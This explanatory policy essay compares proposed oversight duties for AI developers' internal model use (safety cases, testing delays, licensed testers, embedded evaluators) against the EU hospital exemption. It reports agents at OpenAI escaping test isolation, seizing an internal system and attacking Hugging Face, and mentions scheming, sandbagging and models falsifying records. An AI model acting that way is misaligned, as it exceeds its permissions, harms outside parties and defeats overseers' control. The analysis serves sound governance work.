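Neither the United States nor the EU issues permits for testing AI agents, but researchers, campaigners and AI companies have proposed other duties that would apply before release. The proposals differ mainly in what triggers the duties and who checks that companies comply.

### Rules that a company enforces on itself

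In 2025 Stix and colleagues proposed that developers test a model for scheming before any internal use. The test would become part of the developer's *frontier safety policy*, a plan for managing severe risks that many large developers already publish. The company would decide in advance which staff may use the model and on what conditions, possibly with security clearances for the widest access. A new board and a technical team, both inside the company, would supervise these decisions.

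Before internal use began, the company would also write a system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Developers usually publish one at release, but this one would go to cleared staff and relevant government agencies. The company would also draw up emergency plans with the government.

This would put the developer in much the same position as a hospital under Article 5(5), because it would do most of the checking itself and wouldn't need an agency to approve the model. Stix and colleagues addressed their advice to companies, but they say they did so because their work was limited in scope, not because they think governments should stay out. They suggest that a government could offer energy supplies or better security in return for information. A company that needed neither could decline to share the information.

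OpenAI has also called for developers to make a *safety case* before a large training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's own version, which divides a model's life into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before each new stage. The company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Its safety advisers may review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

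These reviews start earlier than they would under a rule triggered by release, and OpenAI accepts that they slow its releases. However, OpenAI itself decides whether its evidence is good enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi doubts that any requirements for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it. He claims that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 but follows a separate policy.

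Other writers are less specific about the duties but clear about when they should start. METR argued in January 2025 for forecasting a model's abilities before training it and testing for dangerous ones earlier. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

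Kwon and Casper map possible ways to close their three gaps, along with the trade-offs, so that lawmakers can decide deliberately whether to cover internal use. A broad definition of internal use would settle which models a law covers, but would also include small experiments. Assessing a model after every change would keep the assessment current, but would take up a great deal of researchers' time. Regulators with direct access to company records would know much more, but more people would then know the company's secrets.

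### Making developers wait

Anna Wang has proposed a minimum testing period before a company may use a new model internally. The period would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90, counted from the day the company files the model's fingerprint with an auditor. Such a fingerprint is normally a short code computed from the model's files, and it changes if the files change. The auditor could later use it to confirm that staff were using the same model the company had tested, without holding a copy.

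Ten days may be too short for a thorough test. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks, as miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three weeks actively evaluating it.

A fingerprint also suits a finished model better than one that keeps changing. If every round of further training restarted the waiting period, staff might never get to use the model. If it didn't, a company could file an early version and then use a much more capable one. The fingerprint would also stay the same if an engineer gave an unchanged model new tools.

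Anthropic has adopted a narrower delay. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model helps to build a better one. The same article reports that METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. In September, Anthropic had said that it had not seen a doubling in speed.

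The usual objection to such rules is that they slow research down, which Amodei accepts because he wants a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that capabilities must advance more slowly so that the work of preventing risks can keep up.

The objection is stronger when it concerns safety research. Researchers have to run a new model to find out whether it deceives its monitors, so a delay could postpone the discovery of a danger. Anthropic's rule therefore exempts work on security, safety and alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Safety work also overlaps with work on capabilities, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for building its successor. The exemption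 is a fair answer to the objection, but someone outside Anthropic needs to check how the company classifies its projects.

Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about another step Anthropic announced, moving the start of training for its next model from November to January. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see training begin. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share prospectus also mentions a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

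A delay can also come at the wrong stage. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release unless the company also delays development and internal deployment. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release for months in 2026, while its research staff were already reporting large gains from a preview version. A rule that delayed only public release could therefore widen the gap between what a company can do and what outsiders know it can do.

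### A regulator that can refuse permission

Amodei's legislative proposals go further than any of these. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) explains that companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block training and internal deployment as well as commercial release.

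This would be much stricter than the hospital exemption, because an AI developer could need approval even to train a model.

Regulators may lack the skill to make such decisions, so the plan would license outside testers, much as the EU designates notified bodies for medical devices. Some evidence suggests that outsiders can do the work. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money for this kind of testing exists.

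But there are few such organisations, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it overlooks a kind of danger at one company, it may well overlook it at the other. Zvi also asks who would decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. An agency that licensed testers would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad one. The shortage of skilled regulators is a reason to introduce these powers gradually, but it doesn't justify leaving companies unchecked in the meantime.

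Companies might also move their research to countries with lighter rules. Unlike a hospital, which can't easily move its patients, a developer can train a model wherever it has a data centre. Amodei's reply mostly concerns China. In Zvi's summary, he argues that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead, but each new model would require another wait.

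That reply doesn't deal with an American company that moves a research team to a friendly country. A law could cover such a company by applying to anyone who sells AI in the United States, wherever they train it. The sale would determine which companies the law covered, but not when their duties began. Enforcement would still be harder, because inspectors can't simply enter an office abroad.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, unlike the June discussion draft. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with the new rules.

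### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. These evaluators could read records that a company would never publish and ask staff why they had ignored a warning. If the evaluators were present all the time, the company would not have to decide when testing ended and use began.

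Anthropic began giving independent evaluators employee-level access to its models in October, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the first organisation to receive it. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of a model's design.

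METR can also tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removals, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors, including during internal deployment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR's two assessments will focus on OpenAI's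 largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour.

Critics say this is much less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

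OpenAI's publication rules are also tighter than Anthropic's. Zvi quotes Apollo's account of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

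The restriction on talking to employees is probably the most serious. People who want to report a problem, as former Theranos employees did, may stay silent if their employer must be told first. OpenAI can reasonably want to prevent assessors from publishing office rumours as fact. It could do that by checking claims before publication, without controlling who talks to whom.

Companies also worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets or security details. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. This is a good answer to demands for full publication, but attackers can target the evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed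 METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on company equipment, as Anthropic does, should reduce the risk because fewer files leave the company.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners permanently in the largest banks, but those examiners work for a public authority. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and could presumably end the arrangements, so an evaluator may hesitate to publish something that would make it lose future access. Anthropic bars its evaluators from holding equity in the company, but that removes only one source of pressure.

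### The Article 5(5) conditions as duties for AI developers

None of these proposals is based on the hospital exemption. If lawmakers did want to adapt the conditions in Article 5(5) to an AI developer, the result might look like this:

| Condition for a hospital | Duty for an AI developer | Existing or proposed AI rule | Where the translation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer to another legal entity | Let nobody outside the company use the model | No clear counterpart, though release brings extra duties | Agents can reach other people's computers while the model stays in-house |
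| Appropriate quality management | Written rules on access, changes, monitoring and isolation | SB 53 and RAISE frameworks; OpenAI's reviews before each stage | Auditors have no settled professional standard to apply |
| No equivalent device on the market | Use a released model where one would do | No clear counterpart | Companies value the internal model because it is ahead of the market |
| Information for the authority on request | Provide test results, logs and reasons for use | AI Office powers, where the AI Act applies; the federal Risk Evaluation bill | The authority must know that the model exists |
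| Public declaration | Publish the model's existence, purpose and known safety gaps | California and New York require a public framework, but no list of internal models | Details could help thieves and competitors |
| Technical file that matches the device | Record the training, permissions, safeguards and test results of the version in use | EU model reports; safety cases; Wang's fingerprint | The model and its tools may change every week |
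| Review of experience and corrective action | Study the logs, fix faults and record why use may resume | Incident reporting in the EU, California and New York | Agents may falsify records, and victims may not know whom to tell |
| No manufacture on an industrial scale | Limit the number of agents or their computing power | No clear counterpart | Nobody has set a number |

The conditions about records translate best. A developer already has most of the information that a technical file would need, and automated logs could keep much of it up to date. The file should cover permissions and tools as well as weights, because an agent's permissions and tools largely determine what it can do to outsiders. A developer could also publish a short declaration without much risk if the declaration gave the model's general purpose and the developer disclosed the model's weaknesses only to the authority.

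The duty to provide information on request would work better alongside a duty to notify the authority before first use, which Switzerland already imposes on hospitals. An AI developer would need to give notice earlier, before its first risky test, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins both happened during testing.

A more basic difficulty is that AI developers have no detailed standard comparable to the MDR's safety and performance requirements, which hospitals must still meet when they use the exemption. If lawmakers copied Article 5(5) without first writing such a standard, they would exempt developers from outside checks without imposing the safety duties that make the hospital exemption defensible.

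### What would count as an equivalent model?

The condition that no equivalent device is on the market is the hardest to translate. Applied literally, it would exempt the most capable and least understood models most easily.

It could also require OpenAI's engineers to send confidential code to an equivalent model run by Anthropic, if the market included other companies' products, as it does for a hospital. To avoid this, the comparison would have to be with the developer's own released models.

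A more useful version would apply to each task separately. The Californian company from the earlier example would have to explain why a released model with its usual safeguards couldn't do the work. Its staff could probably use the released model to summarise meetings or fix simple bugs, and keep the internal one for tasks where it performs much better. The company would also have to justify each safeguard it removed and each permission it added. This would keep the medical rule's preference for the better-checked tool while allowing for differences between models.

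Researchers would lose some time to paperwork. The company would also still make the comparison itself, so it could exaggerate the internal model's advantages, as a hospital team can with its own device. To limit the paperwork, the company could justify whole categories of work at once, and an evaluator could check a sample.

Lawmakers could also reverse the condition, so that a developer had more duties when its model had no equivalent. If a new model did much better than any released one on tests of hacking or AI research, the developer would have to strengthen the model's isolation and bring in outside testers before going further. This rule resembles the medical condition less closely but suits the risk better, because nobody has experience with a model that far ahead. It would require tests that measure the lead reliably, and a developer might be tempted to make its model look weaker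 than it is.

The European Commission has proposed dropping the equivalence condition for in vitro diagnostics, so lawmakers writing AI rules have little reason to treat it as essential.

### Which duties would have mattered in July 2026?

OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never planned to release, is a useful test of these ideas.

Several duties would have made no difference. A ban on transfers wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI didn't give the model to anyone else. The equivalence condition wouldn't have helped either, because no other model can replace the prototype in a test of that prototype. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model before release could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because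 it was seeking a role as an embedded evaluator, but the point is hard to dispute for a model that was never going to be released.

A waiting period would probably have made no difference. Wang's proposal sets aside time for testing before internal use, and a hacking evaluation is the kind of test a company would run then. Anthropic's 14-day rule delays only the use of a model to improve later models.

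An authority could have learned of the prototype in the spring through a notification or technical file, as long as the duty applied to models in training and testing. OpenAI would also have mentioned in the file that it ran some tests with safeguards off, but it would have described those tests as isolated because it believed they were. An official would have seen reason for alarm only if they doubted that description.

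Authorities did have a more general warning about rogue deployments, which METR published before July. METR had access to unedited written reasoning from internal models at OpenAI and three other developers. However, it could not require changes, and no authority had a duty to respond to the warning.

Incident reporting could have given more specific notice, depending on the deadline. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. With a 24-hour deadline, the authority would have heard about this by 6 July, the day before cyber evaluations resumed. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, the day agents reached the public internet and three days before they began to break into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack.

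The existing state laws would probably not have required a report at that point, because nobody was hurt. A useful rule would have to cover near misses, in which a model gets past its controls without causing serious harm. The authority would then receive many minor reports and need enough staff to notice the important ones within days.

California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has ruled on these claims yet. If some of the 80 happened before July, a duty to report near misses might have let the state see a pattern in time to act.

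The duty to take corrective action might also have helped. If OpenAI had been required to explain in writing why it was safe to resume evaluations on 7 July, someone might have rechecked the connection to the outside world. But a hurried team can write a poor explanation, so ideally an outsider would have had to approve it.

An embedded evaluator with access to the monitoring systems could have seen the first alert on 27 June and disagreed with the on-call staff who let the run continue. But neither company has said its evaluators can stop a run. An evaluator who could only publish would have had about two weeks to persuade the staff or go public.

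The most direct protection would have been to check the test's isolation beforehand, similar to the conditions that pesticide permits attach to riskier trials. OpenAI has since decided that it should train frontier models without live internet access. It also has its strongest models try to escape, to find weaknesses first. Both precautions are sensible, but METR and Redwood's success against OpenAI's monitoring suggests that outsiders should test the isolation too.

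This would also reduce the problem of separating testing from use. OpenAI's policy treats work in isolated environments as research, and practical work by employees as internal deployment. An inspector can test whether a model can reach the internet, the company's production code or other people's data, while a company can dispute what a task is for. If duties increased with that access, a safety researcher could run small experiments in a sealed environment with little paperwork. A company that wanted to connect hundreds of persistent agents to a network would have to show that it could contain them, even if it called the work a test.
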